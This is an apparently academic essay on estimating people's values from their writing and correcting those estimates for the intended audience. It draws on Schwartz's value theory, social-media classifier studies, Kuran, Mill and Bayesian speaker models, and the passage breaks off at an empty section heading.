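# Correcting Estimates of a Person's Values from Their Writing by Modelling the Intended Audience

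## What it means to read values from writing, and where the audience comes in

Value inference from text means estimating what matters to a person from their writing, such as posts, messages, comments and essays. Psychologists use it to study people who will never fill in a questionnaire. Computer scientists use it to rank social media feeds, or to build programs that answer questions as a given user would. The difficulty in all these uses is that people write for a particular audience. A nurse who distrusts her hospital's management may tell her sister so and then write a cheerful post about teamwork for a professional network. A program given only the post will attribute to her the priorities she showed employers and colleagues. She may also hold those priorities, but the post alone is not enough to tell.

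An expressed value is the value a text appears to show when a reader or a model scores it. A sincere value is one the writer holds regardless of any wish to make an impression. Researchers dispute whether the sincere value is one well-defined thing.

### Schwartz's values and how psychologists measure them

A value, in this literature, is a lasting priority that guides a person's judgments across many situations. Most of the work on text takes its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2022) separates values from attitudes and norms, which usually concern a particular action, object or situation. For example, a person's opposition to a new motorway is an attitude, while the concern for nature behind it is a value that will also affect how they vote or shop. People rank the values differently, and since most choices involve several of them, the trade-off guides what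 people do. Schwartz adds a condition that matters for text: a value influences action when it is important to the person and the context makes it relevant.

| Value | What the person seeks | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
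| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for self and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close by | Self-transcendence |
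| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The ten values form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible, so one act can serve both, and values on opposite sides conflict. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) treats the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide as finely as they like, and the newer version of the theory divides it into 19 values. One of these is "face", the security and power that come from maintaining a public image and avoiding humiliation. Since the theory counts the wish to look good in front of others as a value, it is awkward to treat all concern for an audience as noise.

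The usual instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person ("It is important to her never to annoy anyone"), and the respondent rates how similar that person is to them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". This is meant to let people recognize their own values in a comparison even if they have never put them into words. To score it, researchers average the items for each value and subtract the respondent's average over all items. Someone who averages 4.5 overall and 5.5 on benevolence gets +1.0 for benevolence. The subtraction gives a profile of relative priorities and cancels out some people's habit of agreeing with everything.

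The revised questionnaire has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested it on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. The questionnaire is designed to measure values without reference to context. Schwartz notes that a person's priorities at work or with family may vary around the general ones, and that researchers can reword the instructions to measure this variation. Studies of text mostly check their estimates against the general profile, though people can describe themselves too favourably on a questionnaire too.

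### From word lists to language models

An early method counts words. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Individuals’ Personal Values from Social Media Word Use*, gave a 21-item version of the questionnaire to users of the discussion site Reddit. They kept 799 respondents and collected up to 1,000 recent posts and comments from each. They counted words with a standard dictionary that sorts vocabulary into more than 60 categories, such as family, anxiety and swearing. Users high on conservation wrote more about family and home and swore less. Users high on self-enhancement wrote more about work. Across five broad value dimensions, scores fitted from word use correlated with questionnaire scores at .35 to .41.

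That sounds respectable, but a second test was harsher. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell users in the upper half on a dimension from users in the lower half, and checked them on users held out of the training. Given one user from each half, the best classifiers ranked the pair correctly 56% to 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Word counts could help to rank a large crowd. They could not place an individual with any confidence. (Boyd and colleagues, in 2015, asked people to write for the purpose instead of collecting what they had already posted.)

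Later work focused more on the classifier. Silva, Lo and Lim (2020), in *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features*, collected 383,335 Facebook posts from 125 students in Singapore, extended the dictionary to cover Singlish, the local English-based creole, and built a model that uses the correlations among values. They then applied it to the public tweets of 85,308 people. Audience affects this design in two ways. The students had to remove sensitive posts before handing over their archives, so the training data had been edited once for friends and again for researchers. Applying the model to Twitter also assumes that people express their values there much as they do on Facebook.

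Other researchers train classifiers to label the values in a passage instead of those of a person. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora et al., 2024) does this for Reddit and splits the task in two. Annotators judged how far a sentence expresses a value, and separately whether its stance towards that value is positive or negative. Under their guidelines, a sentence that violates a value still expresses it, so a post mocking obedience is labelled as about conformity, with a negative stance.

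With a large language model, the researcher can supply definitions of the values instead of training a model. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a prompt, with a few worked examples, for having OpenAI's GPT-4o code tweets for the presence and magnitude of each of the 19 values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a prompt with a scale from 1 to 6 and a useful rule that merely naming a value doesn't count. For example, a text counts as benevolent only if it recommends actually helping someone. The prompt is used there to grade a model's output, but the rule would suit human writing just as well, since a writer can easily mention an admired value. Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, have language models annotate non-English posts and then train a smaller model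 on the labels, which makes scoring at scale practical.

### What the estimates are for

Some uses require only the values expressed in the text. For example, a platform that shows users fewer posts about power doesn't need to know whether the writers meant what they wrote. Other uses depend on the values the writer actually holds. The most demanding of these is predicting someone's judgment on a question they never wrote about, because the prediction relies on values inferred from their writing on other topics.

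Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat for about a month with a bot that behaved like a curious friend. A language model then read each person's chats and filled in the 57-item questionnaire on their behalf. Its scores correlated with the participants' own at about .58 when aggregated by value. On average, it matched the person's exact answer 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The model also answered five questions in each person's voice, such as what the wealthy owe society, and participants rated how much each answer was like them without knowing how the researchers had produced it. Answers built from the chats scored 77% of the way up the scale, compared with 73% for answers built from questionnaire scores alone and 51% for answers built from random values. As Yun and colleagues acknowledge, the ratings mixed position with style,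 so an answer in the right tone could score well despite expressing a view the person does not hold.

Larger studies with richer material give a mixed picture. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) reports that models working from long interviews with 1,052 people reproduced their answers to a national survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites later figures of 0.83 with interviews and 0.74 with demographic facts alone, so the interviews added nine points. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that in one dataset of simulated respondents, accuracy was 0.765 from demographics alone and 0.757 after the model had also seen five hundred of the person's own answers. It also cites a large study in which simulated answers correlated with the real person's at only 0.20 on average. Accuracy overstates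 how well these systems tell one person from another, because a model that always gives the most common answer will often be right. Correlation is the better test, and the evidence from it is weak.

### How far readers disagree about a single post

All these methods assume that a text expresses values that readers can identify. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested how far readers agree on what those values are. They recruited 281 American users of X to install a browser extension, which copied 265,442 posts from their feeds. After removing posts that were private, unsuitable or hard to understand, the researchers drew a sample that favoured posts likely to express some value. A second group of 1,079 people, who had passed a short training, each rated 30 posts for the 19 values on a scale from 0 to 6. This produced 32,370 sets of ratings on 5,211 posts, with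 a median of six readers per post.

For each post, Epstein and colleagues compared two raters' rankings of the 19 values using a rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation).

| Who the rater was compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no extra training | 0.165 |
| One other person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on 600 high-agreement posts | 0.294 |
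| The same model, adjusted to the individual rater | 0.334 |

The adjustment in the last row drew on 25 extra ratings from each person, on posts chosen because people disagreed about them.

These numbers understate the underlying agreement. Most posts score zero on most values, so one small difference can change the whole ranking, and cases where a rater gave all zeros are excluded even if every other rater did the same. Epstein and colleagues call the measure extremely conservative for this reason. On the rating scale itself, a rater differed from the mean of the other raters by 1.1 points on average. The gap was 1.6 points for humility and 0.4 for personal security, the latter probably in part because few posts express personal security at all. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and a current one might do better without extra training.

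Still, the raters did disagree, partly because of their own values. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly a rater held the value predicted whether that rater would see it in a post. An expressed value therefore depends partly on who is reading. The raters were also strangers to the writers, so they lacked the context that friends would have for a joke meant for them. We don't know whether the intended readers would have agreed more. The study also didn't measure the writers' own values, so it is evidence about how well people can read expressed values, not about how well they can infer what a writer sincerely values.

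### Self-presentation and the imagined audience

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the standard account of why the intended reader matters. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956), he treated social life as a performance in which people put on different "fronts" for different audiences. Later writers use the term self-presentation for the way people shape what they say, deliberately or by habit, to influence how others see them. It need not involve deceit. A person may be trying to match what the audience expects, or to get others to see her as she sees herself.

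Goffman was writing about face-to-face encounters. People writing online usually can't see their readers and have to imagine them. The communication researcher Eden Litt named this mental picture the imagined audience. It can be quite wrong, since a post written for a few friends may reach thousands of strangers. Writers also have time to revise, which gives them more control over the impression they make than they would have in conversation.

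On social media, audiences that a person would normally meet separately, such as relatives, colleagues and old classmates, can all read the same post. This is called context collapse. No single way of presenting oneself suits all these readers. Some writers therefore write for the strictest reader they can think of, while others keep to safe subjects or address one group without adjusting for the others. An analyst who has only the text may be unable to tell which of these the writer did.

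*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) notes that the topics that come up and the positions a person ends up defending differ between relationships. Strength of wording is a third effect. The three are worth separating because they distort an estimate in different ways.

**Topic.** An audience affects what comes up at all. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues rated himself 5 out of 6 on caring about his country's stability, and the model gave him 2, on the ground that he did not seem to think about it. The subject had never come up in the chats. Silence of this kind is missing evidence, and the model read it as evidence of indifference. (The participant, on seeing the explanation, began to doubt his own answer.)

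A person may take different stances on the same topic with different audiences. A man who argues among friends for breaking an unjust law may tell his congregation that even an unjust law must be obeyed. Both texts are about conformity, and a scheme like the one Borenstein and colleagues used would record it in both, with opposite signs. The estimate of how he regards conformity can therefore be the opposite of his actual view.

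A writer may keep the same topic and side but express a value less strongly for a particular audience. Word-count methods seem especially vulnerable to this. In the Reddit data, swearing and words of absolute certainty ("always", "never") were both associated with lower conservation, and people avoid both when they write politely at work. The same woman would then seem more attached to order when she writes to her manager than when she writes to her friends. If she toned down every value equally, the estimate would change little, because value profiles are relative and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking can change when a writer plays down some values but not others, such as ambition but not kindness.

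### The correction problem

In one line of notation:

text ~ p(text | value, audience, topic)

What a person writes depends on their values, the audience and the topic, with some chance variation. Value inference works backwards from the text to the values. The scoring methods described above mostly leave out the audience, which amounts to assuming that everyone writes for the same readers. Correcting the estimates means modelling the audience each person was writing for.

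Comparing only texts on the same topic does not adequately correct for the audience, because both the audience and the writer's values influence the choice of topic. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who care about achievement talk more about work because they seek out such discussions. Holding the topic fixed therefore removes some of the audience's influence, but also some of the evidence about values.

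Researchers have proposed three sources of extra information:

- private writing by the same people, to compare with what they write in public
- data on the platform and the recipients, which show who could read a text
- behavioural records, such as donations, purchases or searches, to check words against deeds

Researchers have mostly studied these three in separate literatures, with different measures of success. No tested system yet combines them in a single corrected estimate of a person's values.

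## Which self the corrected estimate should describe

Anyone who corrects an estimate for audience has to decide what the corrected number should describe. "What the writer really values" could mean what she would say if nobody were watching, what she would defend in front of others, a different profile for each of her relationships, or what she would endorse after thinking it over. For many people and many values, these are probably similar, but they differ in the cases where a correction would matter most.

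Much of the relevant argument comes from a long dispute in political theory over whether people should vote secretly or openly. The comparison is imperfect, because a vote settles one question while a value is a lasting priority. But the secret ballot is a clear example of expression without an audience, and its critics thought carefully about how an audience affects people.

### The private self

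The best-known account of hidden opinion is the economist Timur Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), which tries to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Kuran argues that people who disliked the regime hid their opinion while the opposition looked weak. He calls this preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from the one held in private. A person's private preference is the position they would take in a secret ballot.

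In Kuran's model, each person chooses what to say in public by adding up two things:

total = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here y is the position a person states and x is the one they privately hold. R is the reputational payoff, the rewards and punishments for being known to hold y, and it grows with the number of people on the same side. N is the value of integrity, which falls as y moves away from x. The model leaves out any hope of changing the regime, because one person's statement has almost no effect on that. The integrity term explains why the Shah's supporters didn't all desert him at once when he began to lose. Those who preferred him most strongly held out longest, because lying would have lowered N most for them.

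An analyst who reads public writing sees y and may want x. The case for making x the target needs three premises:

1. The person has a preference that exists apart from the pressure to say one thing or another.
2. When nobody else is watching, that pressure is gone and the preference comes out.
3. This is the preference that the estimate ought to describe.

Kuran assumes the first of these by treating private preferences as fixed from outside the model. That seems reasonable for the few months of a revolution but less so for a lifetime, since a man who has praised obedience in public for thirty years may have come to admire it. People may also not know what they value. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews economic models in which people have real traits and goals but are unsure what they are, and form beliefs about them partly by watching their own behaviour. If that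 is right, a diary records what its writer believes about herself, which can be wrong or flattering. In *Now out of Never*, a later paper on Eastern Europe in 1989, Kuran wrote that people who hid their hostility to their governments had misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising, but he did not mean that they were wrong about what they wanted.

One problem with the second premise is that people are still their own audience when they are alone. Bénabou and Henkel cite experiments in which people's wish to think well of themselves affected their private decisions about giving to charity and their answers to anonymous surveys. Someone who wants to see herself as generous has a reason to present herself that way in her diary.

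The secret ballot is also a flawed measure of what people want. In *Unveiling the Vote*, Brennan and Pettit imagine a middle-class American choosing between Bush and Dukakis in the 1988 presidential election. He would be $12,000 better off under Bush and, on generous assumptions, has a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the result, so voting for Bush is worth about one dollar to him. If his friends admire people who care about the poor, being able to tell them truthfully that he voted for Dukakis may easily be worth more. He therefore votes for Dukakis, even in secret, while preferring that Bush win. The same reasoning applies to private writing. A person can use a diary to let off steam or try out a pose because the words usually have no consequences.

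Critics of secrecy reject the third premise. They argue that people without an audience are free of fear but also have less reason to think about what they are saying, so they express spite and passing whims along with their convictions. They conclude that there is no special reason to treat what a person says unobserved as what she stands for.

### The publicly endorsed self

John Stuart Mill opposed the secret ballot in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), though he had once found an argument for it conclusive. He argued that a vote is power over other people, and that nobody can have a right to such power for their own benefit. The vote is therefore a trust, and a voter is no more free to follow his personal wishes than a juror is. So the people the vote affects are entitled to see how he uses it.

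Mill also thought that many voters have "two sets of preferences", one based on private grounds and one on public grounds, and would like to admit only to the public ones. He argued that having to account for a vote pushes them towards a choice they can defend, and that they more readily vote from malice or class interest in secret.

Brennan and Pettit reworked this argument for voters who care mainly about money and social approval. Suppose a man expects his friends to ask how he voted. Saying that the candidate suits him gives them no reason to vote the same way, so he needs a reason that counts for them too. The easiest way to have one ready is to vote for whatever he judges best for everyone. Brennan and Pettit call a vote that a person can support this way "discursively defensible."

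The political theorist Robert Goodin argues in "Laundering Preferences" that people hold several rankings of what they want, and that the setting determines which one they apply. Collective decisions tend to bring out the ethical ranking. Goodin cites anthropologists who watched village meetings in Thailand, where people voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, as the interests of the community gained weight during the discussion. He is explicit that the ethical ranking is no truer than the selfish one. If both are at work in a person, it is a mistake to assume that a public statement hides the person's real opinion.

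People can apply their public-spirited preferences in private, so it is risky to read privacy as a sign of selfishness. Research on American elections, cited by Goodin and by Brennan and Pettit, suggests that voters casting secret ballots respond more to the state of the national economy than to their own finances.

For an estimate made from text, the publicly endorsed self consists of the values a person will state and defend before others. One objection is that people will say whatever their acquaintances find least questionable. Brennan and Pettit reply that most people in a plural society know too many different kinds of people for this to work, and that others will notice the attempt. This reply is stronger for voting than for writing, because an open voter has to choose a side, whereas someone with a mixed readership online can change the subject, and many do. Brennan and Pettit also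 concede that social pressure may do harm in closed communities where everyone thinks alike, and many online groups are like this.

They consider a second objection, that anyone with a little imagination can make a public-spirited case for even the most selfish act. They answer that friends can usually tell when someone is doing this. That may be so, but a model scoring one post by a stranger has much less evidence than a friend does.

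The target also requires the right kind of pressure. Mill accepted secret voting where powerful people can coerce voters, and gave the late Roman republic as an example. Brennan and Pettit make the same exception for intimidation, and their example is Northern Ireland at the time. An analyst will often have to look outside the text to learn whether a writer is answering to her fellow citizens or is afraid of them, because that depends on her situation.

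The weakest premise is that a person's values are more truly their own if they survive public questioning. A value may survive only because it is easy to defend. Mill didn't need this premise, because he was asking how people should use power over others, not which values are truly theirs. He had no objection to secret voting in clubs, where a member decides only whose company he wants and his own inclination is a good enough reason. So even in Mill's argument, whether the private or public preference should count depends on what the decision is for.

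Mill and Kuran both give grounds for treating a public statement that its audience will dislike as fairly good evidence of the private self as well as the public one. Mill observed that people seldom do what they expect others to blame them for unless they have a settled purpose, which usually comes from strong conviction. In Kuran's model, someone who accepts a loss of reputation must have a lot of integrity at stake.

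### A separate profile for each relationship

Koo and colleagues do not choose between the private and the public self. Their Value Faces system builds a value profile from each of a person's chat histories, and they treat no relationship's profile as more authentic than another. They also warn against assuming that what a person expresses is a noisy measure of some underlying trait. They reason that relationships call for different things, and that each profile shows how the person handles one of them. On this view, a difference between two profiles is a finding about the person rather than an error to correct.

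One participant had led one student project and been an ordinary member of another. His messages showed more power and less benevolence in the group he led than in the other. He attributed the difference to what each role required of him. It would be odd to insist that only one set of messages showed his real values.

But the example is consistent with a single set of values. Someone who cares about both power and benevolence will show whichever one the role calls for, so the same priorities could produce both profiles. Koo and colleagues say only that their profiles are not estimates of a person's general priorities. They don't deny that people have such priorities, and their evidence doesn't establish the much stronger claim that there is no single self.

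Several participants also made the comparison that the system avoids. One woman thought the values that stayed constant across her relationships described her, and the ones that varied described how she treated different people. Another participant thought the values in his longest relationship came closest to his questionnaire profile, because that relationship covered so much of his life. A third said he cared about achievement far more than his chats suggested. These are a few people out of 18, and they may be wrong about themselves, but they evidently thought a description of their values could be right or wrong.

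Treating every profile as equally valid is hardest to accept when one of the relationships is based on fear. A prisoner who knows that a guard reads his letters has a relationship with that guard, and the letters show how he manages it. Few people would give the profile from those letters as much weight as the one from his conversations with his wife. A set of profiles is also not enough to answer a question that can have only one answer, such as how a person would vote.

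Still, the view exposes a problem with the usual practice of pooling everything someone has written. The pooled profile depends on whom she writes to most. If she changes jobs and starts sending hundreds of work messages a week, her estimated values will shift even if she hasn't changed.

### The self a person would endorse on reflection

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. An addict may take a drug because he wants it, while also wanting not to want it. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Goodin applies this idea to public policy. If smokers repeatedly try to quit and fail, he argues, their attempts are better evidence of what they want than their smoking is. An official may then set aside a smoker's preference for smoking on the grounds that the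 smoker wants to quit, which is part of what Goodin means by "laundering" preferences.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Suppose a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In the extrapolated sense, he wants box B. The word "coherent" refers to agreement among all of humanity, so it does not apply to one person. Without that part, the idea is to correct a person's wishes for ignorance and haste as well as for audience.

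Using a person's higher-order wishes as the target assumes that those wishes have special authority. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just one more desire, and that appealing to a third level raises the same problem again. Such wishes can also come from an audience. A woman whose family taught her that ambition is shameful may sincerely wish she were less ambitious. If an analyst lets that wish overrule her ambition, the correction restores the influence of the social pressure it was meant to remove.

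Reflection would also need to lead to a definite result. What a person ends up endorsing may depend on which facts she learns first or whom she talks to. Yudkowsky used "spread" for cases where the extrapolation could have many different results.

If an outsider works out what the person would endorse, the outsider's own morals are likely to influence the answer. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this in a series of experiments on the "true self", the supposed deepest and most authentic part of a person. Participants read about someone, such as a deadbeat father, who differed from them in almost every way and whose behaviour had changed for the better or for the worse. They then chose whether the change reflected the person's true self, a "surface self" learned from society or other people, or neither. They attributed morally good changes to the true self more often than morally bad ones.

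In a second experiment, liberals and conservatives each tended to find the true self in changes that fitted their own politics. Newman and Knobe have also used the case of a man who has homosexual desires but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals were more likely to assign the desire to his true self, and conservatives the belief.

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the first two experiments with 803 Americans. The original experiments had 130 and 201 participants. The table gives each effect size as a partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by other factors. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

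| Effect | Newman and colleagues | Lee and Feldman |
|---|---|---|
| Good changes seem truer than bad ones (choice of answers) | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.51) | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.23) |
| Good changes seem truer than bad ones (rating scale) | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.25) |
| Changes that fit one's own politics seem truer | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.11) | 0.35 (0.29 to 0.41) |

The moral effect shrank but remained large, while the political effect, which had been barely detectable, became much stronger. Lee and Feldman changed the rating scale and let people call themselves independents, so the two political figures aren't strictly comparable, but both effects are in the same direction.

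Lee and Feldman also asked how far each change fitted social norms. People tended to see changes they thought more normal as somewhat truer to the self, with correlations mostly between 0.07 and 0.30. These correlations are weak, but they are a problem for anyone who hopes to remove the influence of social approval by asking readers to look for the real person, because the readers' idea of that person may lean towards what society approves of.

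These results don't show that people lack a reflective self. The participants judged invented strangers from a few sentences, and someone with years of a friend's letters would have more evidence. But the results do cast doubt on the method, because an annotator asked what a writer would endorse "deep down" will probably conclude that the writer agrees with them, and a model trained on those labels could learn to do the same.

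### Three hard cases

Consider three writers. A dissident praises the regime in public and criticizes it only to her sister. A man fills his diary with contempt for an ethnic minority, but treats everyone equally at work and argues for equality in public. A fifteen-year-old's messages to a group chat are full of mock cruelty and claims not to care about anything.

| Target | Dissident | Diarist | Teenager |
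|---|---|---|---|
| Private self | Opposes the regime | Holds the bigoted views | Unclear, because friends are watching |
| Publicly endorsed self | No valid answer under threat | Believes in equality | Would not defend the jokes as literal claims |
| Profile for each relationship | Loyal with officials, opposed with her sister | Egalitarian with colleagues; the diary has no other party | Mocking with friends, perhaps earnest with a parent |
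| Reflective self | Probably opposes the regime | Depends on whether he disowns the entries | May not be settled yet |

For the dissident, the private self seems to be the right target, and Mill's exception for coercion keeps the public self from giving the wrong answer. But her public praise of the regime is still evidence about her values. In Kuran's model, she says what serves her best given the danger, and her choice suggests that she puts her family's safety ahead of speaking out. A correction that reversed the praise would get her opinion of the regime right but could still miss how much she cares about safety.

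**The diarist.** To an analyst with only the texts, this man looks just like the dissident, since his private writing contradicts his public writing. An analyst who trusts private texts will describe the dissident correctly but call the diarist a bigot. One who trusts public texts will call him an egalitarian and her a loyal citizen. Many readers will want to trust her private writing but not his, and the true-self experiments suggest this is because those readers approve of dissent and disapprove of bigotry. Suppose a man in a segregated town talks like his neighbours and fills his diary with egalitarian thoughts. Most of the same readers would presumably trust his diary.

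A fair rule therefore needs a basis other than the merit of the hidden view, and coercion is the obvious candidate. The dissident risks prison, while the diarist risks disapproval, and Mill thought it healthy for people to face the disapproval of their fellow citizens. Kuran's equation doesn't distinguish the two risks, because it treats both as a loss of reputational payoff. They are also hard to separate in practice, since a man who would lose his job for saying what he thinks may well regard himself as a dissident.

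The diary itself may help show which thoughts its writer endorses. Next to a hateful remark, one man writes that he is ashamed of having thought it. Another writes that he is tired of having to smile at these people all day. Both have the same bigoted thoughts and behave equally well in public, so their estimates would differ only under the reflective target. The ashamed man might be performing for himself, as Bénabou and Henkel's review gives reason to suspect.

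The estimate for the teenager can go wrong before anyone chooses which self it should describe, because the software may misread jokes. The system misread several of Koo and colleagues' participants this way. It gave one man a low score for universalism in his chats with his mother after taking a joke literally. It rated another man's messages as threatening and religious because he and a friend were joking about *The Exorcist*. A third participant explained that in one close friendship, teasing and bluntness showed familiarity, and more benevolence in the messages meant the two had become more formal. The system ran on a fairly small model, and Koo and colleagues expect larger ones to do better. But some of the missing context was in pictures and shared memories, which no model can recover from the words alone.

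Even when the jokes are read correctly, the corrected estimate is a poor description of the teenager's private self. The chat is closed to parents and teachers, but a fifteen-year-old's friends may be the most demanding audience he will ever have, so restricted access does not make the chat private in Kuran's sense. Ironic remarks are also not always meant as the opposite of their literal content. Some teenagers who joke about despair are in despair, and "only joking" is a convenient excuse after a remark goes down badly. What he would endorse on reflection depends heavily on whether he reflects at fifteen or at thirty.

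### How far the use decides

No target handles all three cases well, which suggests choosing one according to what the estimate is for. This works for prediction. Someone forecasting a secret ballot wants to know what people will do in the booth, which is how Kuran defines the private preference. But the forecaster shouldn't rely only on private writing. If Brennan and Pettit are right, voters in the booth also care about what they will be able to tell their friends, and the research on the economy suggests that they think about the country as well as themselves. For a show of hands at a village meeting, the publicly endorsed self is the better guide. A program that drafts a message to someone's mother needs the profile for that relationship. In each case, a later event shows whether the estimate was right, and nobody has to decide which self is the real one.

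Acting as someone's representative is harder, because there may be no later event to check the estimate against. A representative uses power over other people and has to give reasons for it, so Mill's argument applies and supports using the values a person is willing to defend. That seems right for the diarist, who never asked anyone to act on his diary. A representative who did so would be pursuing aims that the diarist has kept out of his own conduct.

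The same policy would be a disaster for the dissident. A representative guided by her public statements would work for the regime she opposes, and one that voiced her private opinions at an open meeting could get her arrested. A single corrected profile, however accurate, would not be enough, because the representative needs her private views to serve her aims and her public ones to determine what it can safely say on her behalf.

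Choosing the target according to how the estimate will be used also gives a lot of power to whoever makes the estimate. A secret police force would like to predict secret ballots too, and the private self is the right target for that purpose, but that doesn't make the purpose acceptable. One safeguard is to ask people which version of themselves they want others to use. This respects the idea behind the reflective target and would suit the diarist or the teenager, but not the dissident, who can't safely answer.

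In existing studies, the measure used to check the estimates often determines which self they describe. Yun and colleagues used a questionnaire, which makes people's own descriptions of their values the target. Koo and colleagues asked participants how they came across in different relationships, which suits a separate profile for each relationship. Either choice can be defended, but researchers have to justify it by what the estimate is for, because they cannot settle it from data alone.

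## Modelling a writer who adapts to readers

One way to correct for the audience is to model how people with given values write for given readers, and then to work backwards from the text with Bayes' rule:

P(value | text, audience) ∝ P(text | value, audience) × P(value)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior, P(value), is how common the value is, regardless of the text. The writer model, P(text | value, audience), gives the chance that someone with that value would write this text for these readers. The analyst multiplies the two for each possible value and scales the results so they add up to 1.

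### One remark, two audiences

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a population cares about the environment. Among friends, 60% of those who care make a green remark, as do 10% of those who don't. At a workplace with a green norm, the figures are 90% and 60%, respectively. Among friends, 30% of the population cares and makes the remark (half of 60%), and 5% makes it without caring (half of 10%). Someone who makes the remark among friends therefore has a 30/35, or 0.86, chance of caring.

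| | Among friends | At work |
|---|---|---|
| People who care and make the remark | 60% | 90% |
| Others who make the remark | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of caring after a remark | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Chance of caring after silence | 0.31 | 0.20 |

An analyst who pooled equal numbers of people from both settings and ignored the audience would give everyone who made the remark a 0.68 probability of caring, which is too low for the friends and too high for the colleagues. The remark is strong evidence among friends because people who care are six times as likely to make it as people who don't, but only one and a half times as likely at work. At work, silence is stronger evidence that someone doesn't care than it is among friends, because nearly everyone who cares speaks up.

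Multiplying these ratios combines the evidence from two settings, as long as what a person writes in one setting doesn't affect what they write in the other once their value is fixed. Someone who makes the remark at work but stays silent among friends ends up at 0.40, because the silence is stronger evidence than the remark.

Silence is evidence of a person's values only if they had an occasion to speak. Suppose half the staff never post on the company forum, whatever their views. The workplace rates drop to 45% and 30%. The estimate after a remark is still 0.60, but the estimate after silence is now 0.44 instead of 0.20. The model in Yun and colleagues' study did not account for this when it treated silence as indifference.

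The formula also uses the same prior for both audiences, although people choose where they work. If 80% of the staff at the green company care, the remark raises the chance from 0.80 to 0.86, the same figure as among friends. A careful analyst would also need to estimate the share of people who care within each audience and use that as the prior.

### How the rational speech act model works

The green example takes the rates as given, but a theory of the writer should explain why they differ between audiences. The best developed candidate is the rational speech act framework, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. In this framework, a speaker chooses among alternative phrases by considering how the listener is likely to interpret them, and the listener interprets the chosen phrase by working out why the speaker chose it.

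*Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) extended the framework to politeness. In its example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann has a private rating on a scale from zero to three hearts, which Bob doesn't know. The model builds up in four steps.

1. A literal listener, L0, takes words at face value. If he hears "good", he thinks of two or three hearts.
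2. A first-order speaker, S1, chooses words for their effect on the literal listener. For a true rating s and a phrase w, her utility is φ · ln L0(s | w) + (1 − φ) · E[V] − cost(w). The first term rewards leading the listener to the truth. E[V] is the number of hearts he will expect after hearing her, so it rewards kindness. The weight φ runs from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only informative), and longer phrases cost more. She picks each phrase with a probability proportional to exp(α × utility), where a higher α means that she chooses the best phrase more reliably.
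3. A pragmatic listener, L1, reasons backwards from her words: L1(s, φ | w) ∝ S1(w | s, φ) × P(s) × P(φ). This is Bayes' rule again, but he is estimating two things together, namely how good the poem was and how much Ann wanted to be nice.
4. A second-order speaker, S2, anticipates that listener. Her utility is a · ln L1(s | w) + b · E[V] + c · ln L1(φ | w) − cost(w), with E[V] now taken over the pragmatic listener's beliefs. The new third term rewards her when he credits her with the mix of honesty and kindness that she wants to show.

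A simplified version of the model shows the effect. The poem is either bad (worth 0) or good (worth 1), Ann calls it either "bad" or "good", and a literal listener is 90% sure of whatever he hears. α is 1 and costs are ignored. If Ann cares only about informing Bob, she calls a bad poem good 10% of the time. If she cares only about kindness, she says "good" 69% of the time, whether the poem is good or bad. Suppose Bob finds both kinds of poem and both kinds of Ann equally likely. When he hears "good", he puts the chance that the poem is good at 0.67, compared with the literal listener's 0.90. When he hears "bad", he puts the chance that it is bad at 0.75, and he also thinks Ann is more likely to care about informing him than about kindness. An unwelcome statement is therefore better evidence than a welcome one, as Mill and Kuran also supposed.

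### The test of the three goals

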